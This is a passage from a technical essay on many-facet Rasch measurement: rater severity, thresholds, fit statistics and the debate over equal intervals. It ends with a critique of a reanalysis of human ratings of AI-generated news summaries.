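To turn these into probabilities, we give category 1 a weight of 1. Category 2 has a weight of e³ = 20.1, category 3 has 20.1 × e¹·⁵ = 90.0, and category 4 has 90.0 × e⁰ = 90.0. Dividing each weight by their sum, 201.1, gives the first row of the table. The expected rating is the average of the four categories, weighted by their probabilities.

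| Output | Rater | θ − δ − ρ | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | Lenient (ρ = −0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5% | 10.0% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 3.34 |
| θ = 1 | Severe (ρ = 0.5) | 0.5 | 4.0% | 29.5% | 48.6% | 17.9% | 2.80 |
| θ = 0 | Lenient (ρ = −0.5) | 0.5 | 4.0% | 29.5% | 48.6% | 17.9% | 2.80 |

The last two rows are identical. A good output scored by a severe rater has the same distribution of ratings as an output one logit worse scored by a lenient rater. Distinguishing the two cases requires the raters' scores for other outputs, because more ratings of the same kind would follow the same distribution in both.

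For the output with θ = 1, the severe rater's expected rating is about half a point lower than the lenient rater's. For an excellent output with θ = 4, the lenient rater's expected rating is 3.95 and the severe rater's is 3.87, a difference of only 0.08. The raters differ in severity by one logit in both cases, but their expected ratings are closer together near the top of the scale because ratings cannot exceed the maximum.

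The model can also convert a corrected result back to the original scale. For the output with θ = 1, the expected rating from a rater of average severity (ρ = 0) is 3.09, which psychometricians call the output's fair average.

### Thresholds and cut points

A Rasch threshold is the point where two neighbouring categories are equally likely, whereas a cut point in ordinal regression separates all the categories below it from all those above. In the table's first row, θ − δ − ρ equals the top threshold of 1.5, so a 3 and a 4 are equally likely. Each has a probability of only 45%, because the rater could also give a 1 or a 2. A 4 becomes more likely than all the lower categories together only when θ − δ − ρ is above 1.68.

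Rasch thresholds can be in any order, unlike cut points, which have to ascend because otherwise some category would have a negative probability. If the threshold between 2 and 3 is 1, and the threshold between 3 and 4 is −1, a 3 is more likely than a 2 only when θ − δ − ρ is above 1, and more likely than a 4 only when θ − δ − ρ is below −1. A 3 is therefore never the most likely rating, although raters may still use it. Psychometricians call such thresholds disordered.

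### Estimation, the zero point and links between raters

Linacre's program Facets estimates all the values in the model from the ratings by matching totals, according to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*. The program starts from rough values and calculates the total score that the model predicts for each output, dimension and rater. It raises an output's θ if the output's actual total is higher than predicted, and raises a rater's ρ if the rater's actual total is lower than predicted. It repeats this until the predicted and actual totals match, and it estimates the thresholds from the number of ratings in each category.

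Suppose the two raters in the example give another output a 3 and a 4, for a total of 7, and we already know their severities and the thresholds. The expected total is 3.34 + 2.80 = 6.14 with θ = 1 and 7.03 with θ = 2. It equals 7 when θ is about 1.96, so that is the estimate.

If both raters give a 4, this method gives no finite estimate of θ, because the expected total approaches 8 as θ rises but never reaches it. This is a problem for data like OpenAI's, where most raters gave many 7s. The analyst can adjust the total slightly or use Bayesian estimation, as Uto and Ueno do in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*. Bayesian estimation combines the ratings with an assumption about how quality varies between outputs, which keeps the estimate finite.

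The ratings also don't determine where zero is. If we add 1 to every output's quality and 1 to every rater's severity, θ − ρ stays the same and so do the predicted ratings. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero point, usually by setting the mean severity to zero, and does the same for the dimensions and thresholds. A rater with a severity of zero is then typical of the group, but the whole group may be harsh. In the German listening test, Eckes instead set the expert's severity to zero, so the other raters' values show how much harsher or more lenient they were than the expert.

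Fixing one point is enough only if the raters are linked. Suppose raters 1 and 2 score one set of outputs, and raters 3 and 4 score another. We can add 1 to the quality of every output in the second set and to the severity of raters 3 and 4 without changing any prediction, so the ratings can't show which set is better or which pair is harsher. Software can put both sets on one scale if the analyst assumes, say, that the two pairs are equally severe on average. The comparison between the sets then depends on that assumption.

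A link can be indirect. Thomas Eckes describes an example in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), using TestDaF essays. Eighteen raters scored the essays on three dimensions, with two raters for most essays. One of the 18 also scored two essays from each of the other 17 raters. Without this person's ratings, the raters would have fallen into three groups with no connection between them. (How to plan such links is a matter of study design.)

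The model uses only the ratings that exist, so missing ones don't need to be filled in. But the reason they are missing matters. Winsteps' *Missing data* warns that estimates will be skewed if, for example, an analyst codes wrong answers as missing. The same would happen if raters skipped the outputs they found worst.

### Why totals are enough

Matching totals works because the totals contain all the information in the ratings that the model can use. To see this, count each rating as steps above the lowest category, so that a 1 is 0 steps and a 4 is 3 steps. A rating of x steps has a log-probability of x(θ − δ − ρ), minus the thresholds it has passed, minus a term that doesn't depend on the rating. Adding this up over all the ratings gives

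log-likelihood = Σ θₙRₙ − Σ δᵢSᵢ − Σ ρⱼTⱼ − Σ τₖCₖ − (a term without ratings)

Here Rₙ is the total number of steps for output n, Sᵢ the total for dimension i, Tⱼ the total for rater j, and Cₖ the number of ratings in category k or higher. Individual ratings appear only as parts of these sums, which statisticians call sufficient statistics. According to *Sufficient and Necessary Statistics*, Rasch's model is the only one for right and wrong answers that has sufficient statistics in a useful sense.

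In a 1998 exchange in the newsletter *Rasch Measurement Transactions*, Kyung-Jin Cho needed to rank five students who all had a raw score of 26 on the same questions. Some had answered harder questions correctly than others. Benjamin Wright replied that all five must get the same measure, 0.73 logits. A student who gets credit for answering an unusually hard question should also lose credit for failing an easier one, and when totals are equal, every such success on a hard question comes with a failure on an easier one.

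The same reasoning applies to ranking outputs. If every rater scores every output on every dimension, the expected total is the same rising function of θ for each output, so a higher total always means a higher θ. The model therefore ranks the outputs exactly as their raw totals do, however much the raters differ in severity. The listening test was almost complete, with 4.5% of the scores missing, and the raters' order by severity matched the order of their average scores.

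The model can therefore change the ranking of outputs only if the data are incomplete. In the TestDaF essays, one person received 4, 4, 4 and 5, 5, 4 from the two harshest raters, an average of 4.33. Another received 5, 5, 4 and 5, 4, 4 from two of the more lenient raters, an average of 4.50. Their fair averages are in the reverse order, at 4.84 and 4.12. Raw and fair averages correlated at 0.96 across all the essays, but the correction would have changed the final level for 53 people, about one in six.

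The result for complete data also assumes that all raters are equally consistent. Uto and Ueno instead add a parameter for each rater's consistency. In a model of this kind, scores from erratic raters count for less. Suppose a consistent rater has a weight of 2 and an erratic one a weight of 0.5. An output that gets a 4 from the consistent rater and a 2 from the erratic one has a weighted total of 9. An output that gets a 3 and a 4 has a weighted total of only 8, although its raw total is higher. This weighting may use the evidence better, but the ranking is harder to explain to the person ranked second. Zwitser and Maris (2025), in *Ordering Individuals with Sum Scores*, argue that if examiners report a simple sum, accountability requires that it support the same conclusions as the full set of answers.

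### What the model adds to complete data

The model also accounts for spacing. Suppose two systems each produce two outputs, and raters of average severity give each output ten ratings on the scale in the example. System A's outputs both average 3.0, while System B's average 3.8 and 2.1.

| System | Mean ratings of its two outputs | Overall mean | Estimated θ of its two outputs | Mean θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
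| A | 3.0 and 3.0 | 3.00 | 0.84 and 0.84 | 0.84 |
| B | 3.8 and 2.1 | 2.95 | 3.00 and −0.66 | 1.17 |

The model keeps the four outputs in their original order but ranks system B first. Near the top of the scale, a small gain in mean rating corresponds to a large gain in logits, which benefits B's best output. Ranking systems by mean θ can therefore give a different order from ranking them by mean rating, even with complete data and no rater effects to correct. Whether B's lead is justified depends on whether logits are equal units, which researchers dispute.

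The model also provides a standard error for each estimate. For the output that received a 3 and a 4, the estimate of 1.96 has a standard error of about 1.2 logits, so two ratings give only a rough estimate of its quality. The Council of Europe chapter reports standard errors between 0.77 and 0.91 for selected essay writers, who each received six ratings.

Finally, the model predicts every rating, which lets the analyst look for ratings that don't fit.

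### Surprising ratings

For a rating x with an expected value e and a variance w under the model, the standardised residual is

z = (x − e) / √w

Outfit is the average of z² over all of a rater's scores. Infit is the sum of the squared differences (x − e)² divided by the sum of the variances. If the rater's scores vary as much as the model predicts, both are close to 1.

Outfit is much more sensitive than infit to isolated unexpected scores. Suppose that 49 of a rater's 50 scores vary as much as the model predicts, each with a variance of 0.5. The rater gives the other score, a 2, to the excellent output with θ = 4, for which a lenient rater's expected rating was 3.95. The variance for such an easy case is only about 0.05, so the score's z² is about 81. This raises outfit to 2.6, but infit only to 1.15. A high outfit with a normal infit suggests a few slips or a few strange outputs, while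 a high infit suggests that the rater is more generally erratic.

Linacre considers fit values between 0.5 and 1.5 useful for measurement, while other researchers prefer limits of about 0.7 and 1.3. Only two of the 18 TestDaF essay raters had an infit of 1.3 or more. Values well below 1 mean that the scores vary less than the model predicts, possibly because of centrality or halo, or because two raters consult each other.

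Fit statistics describe how consistent a rater is, not how severe. The harshest essay rater had an infit of 0.93 because this person was predictably harsh. The model can correct for such a rater more easily than for one who is sometimes harsh and sometimes generous.

### Differences between raters and between categories

To find out whether raters really differ in severity, the analyst compares the spread of their estimates with the error in them. The separation ratio G is the standard deviation of severity, after removing the part due to error, divided by the typical standard error. Separation reliability is

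R = G² / (1 + G²)

The name is misleading, because a high value is usually undesirable for raters. It means the raters differ reliably, so it matters who scores an output. For the essay raters, G was 6.42 and R was 0.98.

R can be high even when the differences between raters are small. In the listening test, R was 0.76, but the harshest rater marked 52% of the answers correct and the most lenient 57%. With almost 3,000 scores per rater, even small differences can be distinguished from error. The range in logits, which was 0.28 in the listening test and 4.64 for the essays, is easier to interpret.

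The thresholds can help check whether raters use the answers as an ordered scale. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate the hatefulness of social media comments on ten questions, most with five possible answers. The thresholds were in no clear order for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The models' ratings for violence still agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic, was 0.758), so agreement alone doesn't show that raters use all five answers as an ordered scale.

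Analysts often merge neighbouring categories when thresholds are disordered. However, disordered thresholds don't invalidate the model, and the Council of Europe chapter notes that the mathematics doesn't require them to be in order. They may only show that raters seldom need a category, such as the 6 on OpenAI's accuracy scale.

An analyst can also estimate separate thresholds for each rater, which helps to detect centrality. Suppose a central rater of average severity has thresholds of −3, 0 and 3 instead of −1.5, 0 and 1.5. For outputs with θ = 1 and θ = −1, the expected ratings are 3.09 and 1.91 with the usual thresholds, but 2.84 and 2.16 with the central rater's. Because the central rater's thresholds are further apart, this rater tends to give the highest or lowest rating only to very good or very bad outputs.

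Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds as an index of centrality, with large values indicating a central rater. In one passage, they mistakenly associate avoidance of the end categories with closely spaced thresholds instead of widely spaced ones.

Estimating separate thresholds for each rater requires a lot of data. Linacre recommends at least 10 ratings in each category, so a 7-point scale requires at least 70 ratings per rater, and many more for a rater who rarely gives a 1 or a 2.

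### Severity that depends on the output

The basic model gives each rater a single severity for all outputs. But a rater may be harsher towards one system, or towards replies in one language. Psychometricians call this differential rater functioning, and they test for it by adding an interaction term:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − φ − τₖ

Each combination of a rater and a kind of output has its own φ, which is positive if the rater is harsher than usual on that kind of output. Dividing φ by its standard error gives an approximate t-statistic.

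Some analysts check every combination, such as each rater with each question, for ratings that differ from the model's predictions. In the listening test, one rater accepted 92 of 196 answers to one question, although the model predicted about 120. The rater was 0.78 logits more severe on that question than the model expected. Of the 150 combinations of rater and question, this was the only one that remained significant after Eckes corrected for the number of tests. Such interactions were more common among the essay raters, where 10 of the 54 combinations of rater and dimension had an absolute t-value of at least 2.

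Other analysts test for a specific bias. The TestDaF essays showed the writers' names, so Eckes tested whether any rater treated men and women differently, and found no significant case. Another method is to estimate a rater's severity separately under two conditions. Sachdeva and Boudol did this with their language models by reversing the order of the ten questions. With the order reversed, the odds that GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, would choose the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by a factor of 1.84.

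Interaction terms can only show that a rater departs from the general pattern. In Eckes's study, women's essays scored 0.66 logits higher than men's on average. If all the raters had favoured women equally, the model would have attributed the whole difference to the quality of the essays. Eckes concluded that the difference was probably real, but had to rely on earlier research that also found that women write slightly better on average. For the same reason, interaction terms cannot reveal the effect of a confident tone that sways every rater equally.

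### One dimension and independent ratings

The model has a single θ for each output, so it assumes that all the rated dimensions reflect one main quality. If a summary is fluent but false, high ratings for coherence and low ratings for accuracy produce a middling θ that describes neither dimension. Poor fit can reveal this problem, but halo can hide it by making a rater's scores on different dimensions more alike.

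The model also assumes local independence, which means that once we know θ, δ, ρ and the thresholds, one rating gives no further information about another. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish checked this by removing a common factor from the ratings and correlating the residuals across dimensions. The largest correlation was only 0.09 for a typical system, but it exceeded 0.20 for a few systems.

Their check compares dimensions, but repeated ratings of the same piece of work can also violate local independence. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, consider exams in which several raters score each answer and θ is the student's ability. If a student happens to write one unusually good answer, all the raters score that same answer, but the many-facet model treats their scores as separate evidence of ability. As the number of raters grows, the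 model's standard error for θ therefore shrinks towards zero, even though the student has answered no more questions.

The same can happen when θ stands for the quality of a system. Suppose a system's outputs vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and each rating adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. Ten outputs get ten ratings each. The variance of the system's mean is 1/10 from the choice of outputs plus 1/100 from the noise, so the standard error is √0.11 = 0.33. An analysis that treats the 100 ratings as coming from 100 different outputs gives √(2/100) = 0.14. Even with unlimited raters, the standard error could not fall below 0.32, because there are only ten outputs.

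Patz and colleagues propose a model with two stages. In the first, each answer has an ideal rating, which is the rating an unbiased and perfectly reliable rater would give. In the second, each rater reports this ideal rating with some severity and inconsistency of their own. Adding raters makes the ideal ratings more certain, but the estimate of ability can never be more precise than it would be if the ideal ratings were known.

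Linacre replies in *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective* that this depends on the role of the raters. If they are independent experts, another rater contributes new information, as another question would, but if they are scoring machines that should all produce the one true rating, another rater adds no information about the performance. He concedes that in practice raters are usually told both to use their expertise and to conform. OpenAI's raters, whose rubric still left room for judgement, were in this position. But even completely independent experts who all read the same ten summaries can't show how a system would do on an eleventh, so claims about a system need standard errors that account for the number of outputs.

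## Do Rasch measures have equal intervals?

Supporters of Rasch measurement hold that logits form an interval scale when the data fit the model. On this view, the difference in quality between outputs at 0 and 1 logit equals the difference between outputs at 1 and 2 logits, and researchers can average and subtract θ values as they would temperatures. Their best argument uses a mathematical theory for deriving intervals from order alone.

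### Intervals from order

Physicists can establish equal units of weight by combining objects, because two lumps of clay pressed together weigh as much as the two lumps weighed separately. Coherence can't be measured this way, because joining two summaries doesn't add their coherence together. For this reason, many researchers used to think psychological measurement could only rank things and could never establish equal intervals between them.

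In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published another way to construct interval scales, called additive conjoint measurement. It applies to an attribute that depends on two factors, and uses only the order of the attribute's values. Vessonen's *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement* gives their example of the loudness of a tone, which depends on its frequency and intensity. If the order meets certain conditions, we can assign numbers to the levels of each factor so that their sums reproduce the order, and these numbers form interval scales with a common unit.

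For ratings, the two factors could be the quality of the output and the severity of the rater. Two improvements in quality are then equal if each offsets the same difference in severity between raters. In the many-facet Rasch model, an improvement of one logit always offsets one additional logit of severity, whether the output was poor or excellent to begin with.

The best-known condition is double cancellation. The table gives invented probabilities that three raters give a high rating to three outputs.

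| Output | Severe rater | Average rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 65% |
| C | 50% | 70% | 80% |

Every rater prefers C to B and B to A, and the raters' order from severe to lenient is the same for every output, but no additive scale fits the table. B does better with the severe rater (30%) than A does with the average one (20%), so on an additive scale the step from A to B would have to be larger than the step from the severe to the average rater. C does better with the average rater (70%) than B does with the lenient one (65%), so the step from B to C would also have to be larger than the step from the average to the lenient rater.

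Together, these imply that the step from A to C must be larger than the step from the severe to the lenient rater. C should therefore get high ratings from the severe rater more often than A does from the lenient one, but the table shows 50% for C and 60% for A. No recoding that preserves order can remove this contradiction. If the lenient rater gave A a high rating 45% of the time, the table would pass the test.

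Passing is necessary but not sufficient, since larger tables have to meet further conditions. A small table also narrows down the sizes of the steps without fixing them exactly. Fixing them exactly requires factors that vary finely enough for any difference in one to have an equal difference in the other.

### The Rasch model as a probabilistic version

The original theory made no allowance for error, but real answers are noisy. In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979) proposed applying the theory to the probability of a right answer. In the Rasch model, the logit transformation preserves the order of these probabilities and turns each one into the sum of a person's ability and a question's easiness.

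Perline and his co-authors examined two datasets. One contained nine yes-or-no facts that the US parole board used to predict success on parole, such as whether a person had recently held a job, for 490 released convicts. The other came from an intelligence test of 1,094 Danish recruits, which Rasch had used in his book. For each dataset, they grouped people by total score, calculated the share of each group that passed each question or set of questions, and checked all the 3×3 blocks in the resulting table.

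| | Parole data | Recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Testable blocks that violated double cancellation | 24% | 11% |
| Correlation of Rasch abilities with those from the best additive scale | 0.997 | 0.990 |

The first row uses the more demanding of two versions of the test. For comparison, an earlier study of loudness found violation rates between 0.2% and 2.6%. Some violations may be due to chance, because a few score groups had fewer than 20 people and the method has no significance test.

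For the second row, a computer program searched for the order-preserving transformation that came closest to making the table additive. Its results almost matched the Rasch estimates. This supports the logit as the best transformation, but not the claim that the data are additive, since both methods impose an additive scale. The correlation between the program's results and the Rasch estimates was just as high for the parole data, which fitted badly.

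The usual fit statistics did not clearly reveal the problem. The overall statistic for the parole data was 0.91, close to the expected value of 1. In a more specific test, six of the nine questions changed in difficulty between score groups.

### Is the attribute quantitative?

The psychologist Joel Michell has been the most persistent critic of the claim to equal intervals. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008), he accuses psychometricians of accepting that psychological attributes are quantitative without seriously testing this, and of failing to recognise that they haven't tested it. An attribute is quantitative if the differences between its levels have sizes, and ordinal if its levels can only be ranked.

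Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, looks at how six textbooks explain a model's failure to fit. The textbooks mention causes such as a second dimension, but never the possibility that the attribute is merely ordinal. He also argues that ordinal attributes can produce data that fit. One of his examples is a set of test questions that fit the Rasch model even though they are based on Jean Piaget's theory of child development, which puts stages in order but does not make them quantities.

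A Rasch model fits the data perfectly even if every answer is decided by a coin toss, because it can give all people the same ability and all questions the same difficulty. Good fit is therefore weak evidence of equal intervals, and weaker still when researchers have already dropped the questions that fitted badly.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, reply that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. A test of fit examines several assumptions together, including that the attribute is quantitative, that there is only one attribute, and that the response curve has the right shape. Psychometricians often reject models that fail such tests. Michell answers that this tests whether the attribute is quantitative only if psychometricians are as willing to give up that assumption as the others.

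Double cancellation can help here because it separates predictions that need only order from those that need quantity. Borsboom and Mellenbergh accept it as a useful check, but not as a definition of measurement. If one rater is stricter than another with excellent summaries but more lenient with poor ones, the ratings are not additive, even though both raters' scores rise with quality. The quality could still be quantitative, so a violation doesn't prove that there is nothing to measure. This possibility also weakens the case for logits, because equal logits would then represent equal amounts of quality only if the assumed response curve is correct.

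*Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology* (Heene, 2013) criticizes researchers for hardly ever running such checks. Heene writes that he has never seen a psychological article test the conditions before fitting an item response model, and that researchers prefer fit indices that rarely detect problems. He contrasts this with research on decision-making, where violations of similar conditions led to new theories of choice.

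Andrew Kyngdon objects on different grounds. In the strict version of measurement theory, numbers represent relations that people can observe between objects, such as one rod being longer than another. The Rasch model instead concerns the probability of each rating, and we can observe only the rating itself. Borsboom and Zand Scholten (2008), in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics*, agree that fitting the model does not automatically produce a conjoint scale. They think it could in principle, but this depends on what counts as an observable relation, and philosophers have not settled that question. The difficulty is smaller for AI judges because researchers can run a judge on the same output a hundred times from the same starting point and estimate the probabilities by counting its answers. A human rater would remember the earlier ratings.

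### The Rasch paradox

Michell's best-known objection is that the intervals come entirely from error. We can think of a rater as giving the higher of two ratings when the output's quality plus a random error exceeds a threshold. If two outputs are 0.5 and 1.5 units above the threshold, then with the usual amount of error they get the higher rating 62% and 82% of the time, and the model recovers a difference of one logit from these percentages. With a tenth of the error, the percentages are 99.3% and almost 100%. Without any error, both outputs always get the higher rating, so we learn only that both are above the threshold.

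Under the Rasch model, perfect raters would make interval measurement impossible, even though better raters should improve measurement. Michell concludes that psychometricians "derive what they want most (measures) from what they know least", which is the shape of the error.

According to Heene, Klaas Sijtsma replied that a model without error ignores the information within the intervals between thresholds. Heene objects that this assumes the intervals exist. *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics* (Michell, 2014) also rejects Sijtsma's reply.

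The paradox doesn't show that quality is merely ordinal. A balance that only tips left or right also shows only which object is heavier, even though weight is a quantity. If the balance trembles, the lighter object sometimes wins, and how often it wins depends on the difference in weight. To convert that frequency into grams, we need to know how the balance trembles, which we can learn by testing it with known weights. We have no known levels of coherence to test raters with, so the logistic shape of their errors remains an assumption.

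### Adding or multiplying

Even if the Rasch model fits perfectly, the logit is not the only possible unit. If we write A for e^θ and D for e^δ, the model for right and wrong answers becomes

P / (1 − P) = A / D

This formula gives the same probabilities as the additive one. Three outputs at 0, 1 and 2 logits have values of 1, 2.72 and 7.39 on the new scale. The two steps between neighbouring outputs are equal in logits, but on the new scale they are 1.72 and 4.67. We cannot use ratings to choose between the two scales, because both lead to the same predictions.

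Physicists have the same choice between adding and multiplying, and they usually multiply, as when they define momentum as mass times velocity. Luce and Narens (1983) call the additive version, which uses logarithms, "equally satisfactory". Physicists have a reason to prefer kilograms to the logarithm of kilograms, since the kilograms add up when objects are put together, but evaluators of text have no such reason to prefer θ to e^θ.

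The choice of scale can change which system ranks first. In the earlier example of two systems with complete data, system B (3.00 and −0.66 logits) had a higher mean than system A (0.84 for both outputs). But we could equally measure how flawed each output is, using e^(−θ). The mean is then 0.43 for A and 0.99 for B, so by this measure B's outputs are on average more than twice as flawed as A's.

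Correcting for rater severity does not depend on this choice. An improvement of one logit offsets one logit of severity, and on the multiplicative scale both become factors of 2.72. The corrected order of the outputs is the same on both scales.

Vessonen argues that good fit to the Rasch model is evidence for an interval scale, because the model contains the additive structure that conjoint measurement requires. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the tests of fit would have detected violations. If raters and outputs vary widely and the ratings pass demanding tests, it is reasonable to conclude that one extra logit of rater severity offsets one extra logit of output quality anywhere on the scale. But good fit can't show that equal differences in logits are equal differences in quality.

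### Better data or richer models

Psychometricians also disagree about what to do when the data don't fit the Rasch model. Bond (2003), in *Validity and assessment*, describes the model as a set of prescriptions for scientific measurement. On this view, misfit is a reason to rewrite the question or retrain the rater. Others choose the model that best describes the ratings.

Much of the disagreement is about slopes. Suppose a consistent rater has a slope of 2, an erratic one has a slope of 0.5, and both have a severity of 0. When choosing between two neighbouring categories with a threshold of 0, the consistent rater gives an output with θ = 1 the higher category 88% of the time, and the erratic rater does so 62% of the time. For an output with θ = −1, the figures are 12% and 38%. The erratic rater is harsher on the good output and more generous to the bad one, so which rater is more severe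 depends on the output. *Additivity in Psychological Measurement* (Wright, 1985) treats such extra parameters as obstacles to additivity, but leaving them out of the model doesn't make the raters equally consistent.

Uto and Ueno include both consistency and individual thresholds in their generalised many-facet model:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = αᵢαⱼ(θ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ)

Here αⱼ is the consistency of rater j, αᵢ describes how sharply dimension i separates good outputs from bad ones, and τⱼₖ is rater j's threshold for category k. The thresholds allow for raters who overuse some categories.

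Uto and Ueno tested the new model on data from 34 students, who wrote essays on four topics and rated one another's essays. To see how stable the results were, they repeatedly kept only a few ratings per student and correlated the resulting ability estimates. With five ratings, the average correlation was 0.65 for the new model, 0.62 for a many-facet model with individual thresholds and 0.60 for plain averages. With ten, it was 0.77, 0.76 and 0.72, respectively. Uto and Ueno had estimated the raters' habits from all the ratings, so a study with only a few ratings per rater would probably gain less from the new model.

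They also recruited ten more raters and told them to behave in particular ways. Three had to grade each essay after reading it for at most 15 seconds, but they were not especially inconsistent according to the model's estimates. A high αⱼ evidently doesn't prove that a rater read carefully, perhaps because quick impressions can be consistent too.

With 15 raters and a 7-point scale, the basic model has 20 parameters (15 severities and five free thresholds), while the generalised model has 105 (seven per rater). Uto and Ueno point out that extra parameters help only if the improvement in fit outweighs the additional estimation error. When they simulated data in which a fifth of the raters overused certain categories but all were equally consistent, the simpler model with separate thresholds for each rater was slightly more accurate than the generalised model. Raw totals are no longer sufficient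 statistics under the generalised model, because it weights raters by their consistency.

The graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969, describes the probability of reaching a category or any higher one:

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − bₖ)))

An output at the cut point bₖ has a 50% chance of being rated k or higher. An earlier model by Uto and Ueno extends this model with rater severity and consistency. It uses the same spacing between cut points for all raters, so it handles erratic raters well but not those who overuse some categories. Raw totals are also no longer sufficient statistics.

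The hierarchical rater model of Patz and colleagues gives more realistic standard errors when many raters score the same output, but the analyst has to estimate an ideal rating for every output. Uto and Ueno warn that the number of ideal ratings grows quickly with the data, which makes the estimates less accurate.

### Is the simple sum score good enough?

In 2024 Klaas Sijtsma, Jules Ellis and Denny Borsboom published a defence of the sum score, the plain total of a person's answers. Daniel McNeish and Robert Mislevy criticised the defence, and the three replied in *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* (Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, 2025).

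The defence relies on a result about order. If everyone answers the same questions and a suitable item response model fits, people with higher totals tend to have higher latent scores. For ordered categories, this holds exactly under the partial-credit model and approximately under most others. According to the rejoinder, neither critic really disputes this result.

McNeish worries that praising the sum score could "unintentionally preserve psychometric illiteracy among empirical researchers", who often use sum scores without evidence that the scores mean anything. He also thinks sum scores lose information because they can take only a few values. Mislevy regards the sum score as part of an intuitive theory of testing that is too crude for serious work.

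Sijtsma and colleagues agree that researchers should normally check that a model fits before they rely on totals. They reply that the finer distinctions of latent scores are mostly noise, since few tests can separate a latent score of 1.23 from one of 1.24. Many decisions, such as whether to admit a patient to therapy, need only a few categories. Examinees can understand a total, whereas a latent score may depend on weights that nobody told them about. Sijtsma and colleagues do recommend latent scores when people take different tests.

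For ratings, the equivalent of a common test is the complete design described earlier, in which the same raters score every output. If the raters are equally consistent, total scores are enough to rank the outputs. This result concerns only order, so neither side's arguments establish equal intervals.

### Which conclusions need equal intervals

Many conclusions about AI systems require only that the measures put outputs in the right order. Order is enough to conclude that one summary is more coherent than another, that a reply is better than a reference reply marking the minimum standard, or that a new model's outputs are better than the old one's across the whole range of quality. It is also enough to conclude that the new model is better on easy prompts and worse on hard ones, if both differences hold across that range.

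Claims about the size of a gain require equal intervals. Suppose three successive versions of a model are at 0, 1 and 1.8 logits. The gains are 1 and 0.8, so progress seems to be slowing. On the e^θ scale, the same versions are at 1, 2.72 and 6.05, and the gains are 1.72 and 3.33, so progress seems to be speeding up.

The same is true of most interactions. In the earlier example, the new model was one latent unit better than the old one on both easy and hard prompts, but its mean rating rose almost three times as much on the hard ones. If we exponentiate the latent scale, the gain is about 4.5 times as large on the easy ones. Depending on the scale, a developer could therefore conclude from the same ratings that the model improved equally on both kinds of prompt, more on the hard ones, or more on the easy ones.

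Developers can avoid this by reporting gains in terms of ratings. In the three-version example, the first update multiplied the odds of the higher of two neighbouring ratings by 2.72, and the second multiplied them by 2.23. If the model fits, these figures are correct on either scale, and nobody has to decide how much coherence a logit represents.

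## What changes when human ratings of AI output are corrected for rater effects?

Correcting human ratings for rater effects changed which AI systems came first in at least one published analysis, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's reanalysis of OpenAI's news summaries. The new order may result more from how they fitted their models than from the raters.

### OpenAI's summaries reanalysed

The 15 raters gave 6,312 ratings across 639 articles. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish ranked the 19 systems in three ways. First, they averaged the raw scores. Second, they fitted a partial-credit model, which puts the summaries on a logit scale. This model has no term for the rater, so they averaged and rounded the scores of any summary with several raters. Third, they fitted a many-facet model, which estimates a severity and a separate set of thresholds for each rater.

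Most severity estimates were near zero, but raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe and raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient. Rater 10's thresholds were very widely spread for many systems, which indicates centrality, the tendency to overuse the middle of the scale.

Leaving out lead-3 and the human-written references, the top of the ranking changed as follows:

| Analysis | Leading models |
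|---|---|
| Raw means | T5, then a model trained on the news sites' own summaries, then a model trained with human feedback |
| Partial-credit model | T5, then the human-feedback model, then the one trained on the sites' summaries |
| Many-facet model | Two models trained with human feedback |

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that one of the human-feedback models got its scores from severe raters, including the central rater 10. They conclude that developers who rely on raw means might choose an inferior system. But they call the results a proof of concept and want them repeated with more ratings and dimensions.

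### Where the new order could come from

Correcting for rater severity doesn't explain all of the reordering. The partial-credit model, which doesn't correct for raters, already moves the human-feedback model up a place. In the last step, the many-facet model adds rater severity but also replaces separate thresholds for each dimension with separate thresholds for each rater.

The size of T5's lead is another reason for doubt. In OpenAI's published results, T5's mean score for overall quality is 0.67 points higher than the larger human-feedback model's. Suppose a group of severe raters scores one point below everyone else. To account for the whole gap, their share of the human-feedback model's ratings would have to be 67 percentage points larger than their share of T5's. If they scored two points lower, the difference in shares would still have to be 34 percentage points. Such an imbalance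 is unlikely because most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they took on. Coverage was incomplete, however, with fewer than the 12,141 ratings that 19 for each of the 639 articles would have produced.

The most serious problem is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the models separately for each system. A many-facet model has no natural zero, so each fit needs its own zero, usually the average severity of its raters. Suppose two systems are equally good, and three raters have severities of 1, 0 and −1. The first two raters score system A, and the last two score system B.

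| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True mean quality | 1 | 1 |
| True severities of its raters | 1 and 0 | 0 and −1 |
| Severities in a separate fit | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| Mean quality in a separate fit | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Both fits reproduce their own ratings perfectly, because quality minus severity is the same as before for every rater. Yet B appears to be one logit better. The separate fits correct for differences among the raters of one system, but not for the difference between the two groups of raters, which distorts the comparison. In a joint fit, the rater who scored both systems would have only one severity, and the false difference would disappear.

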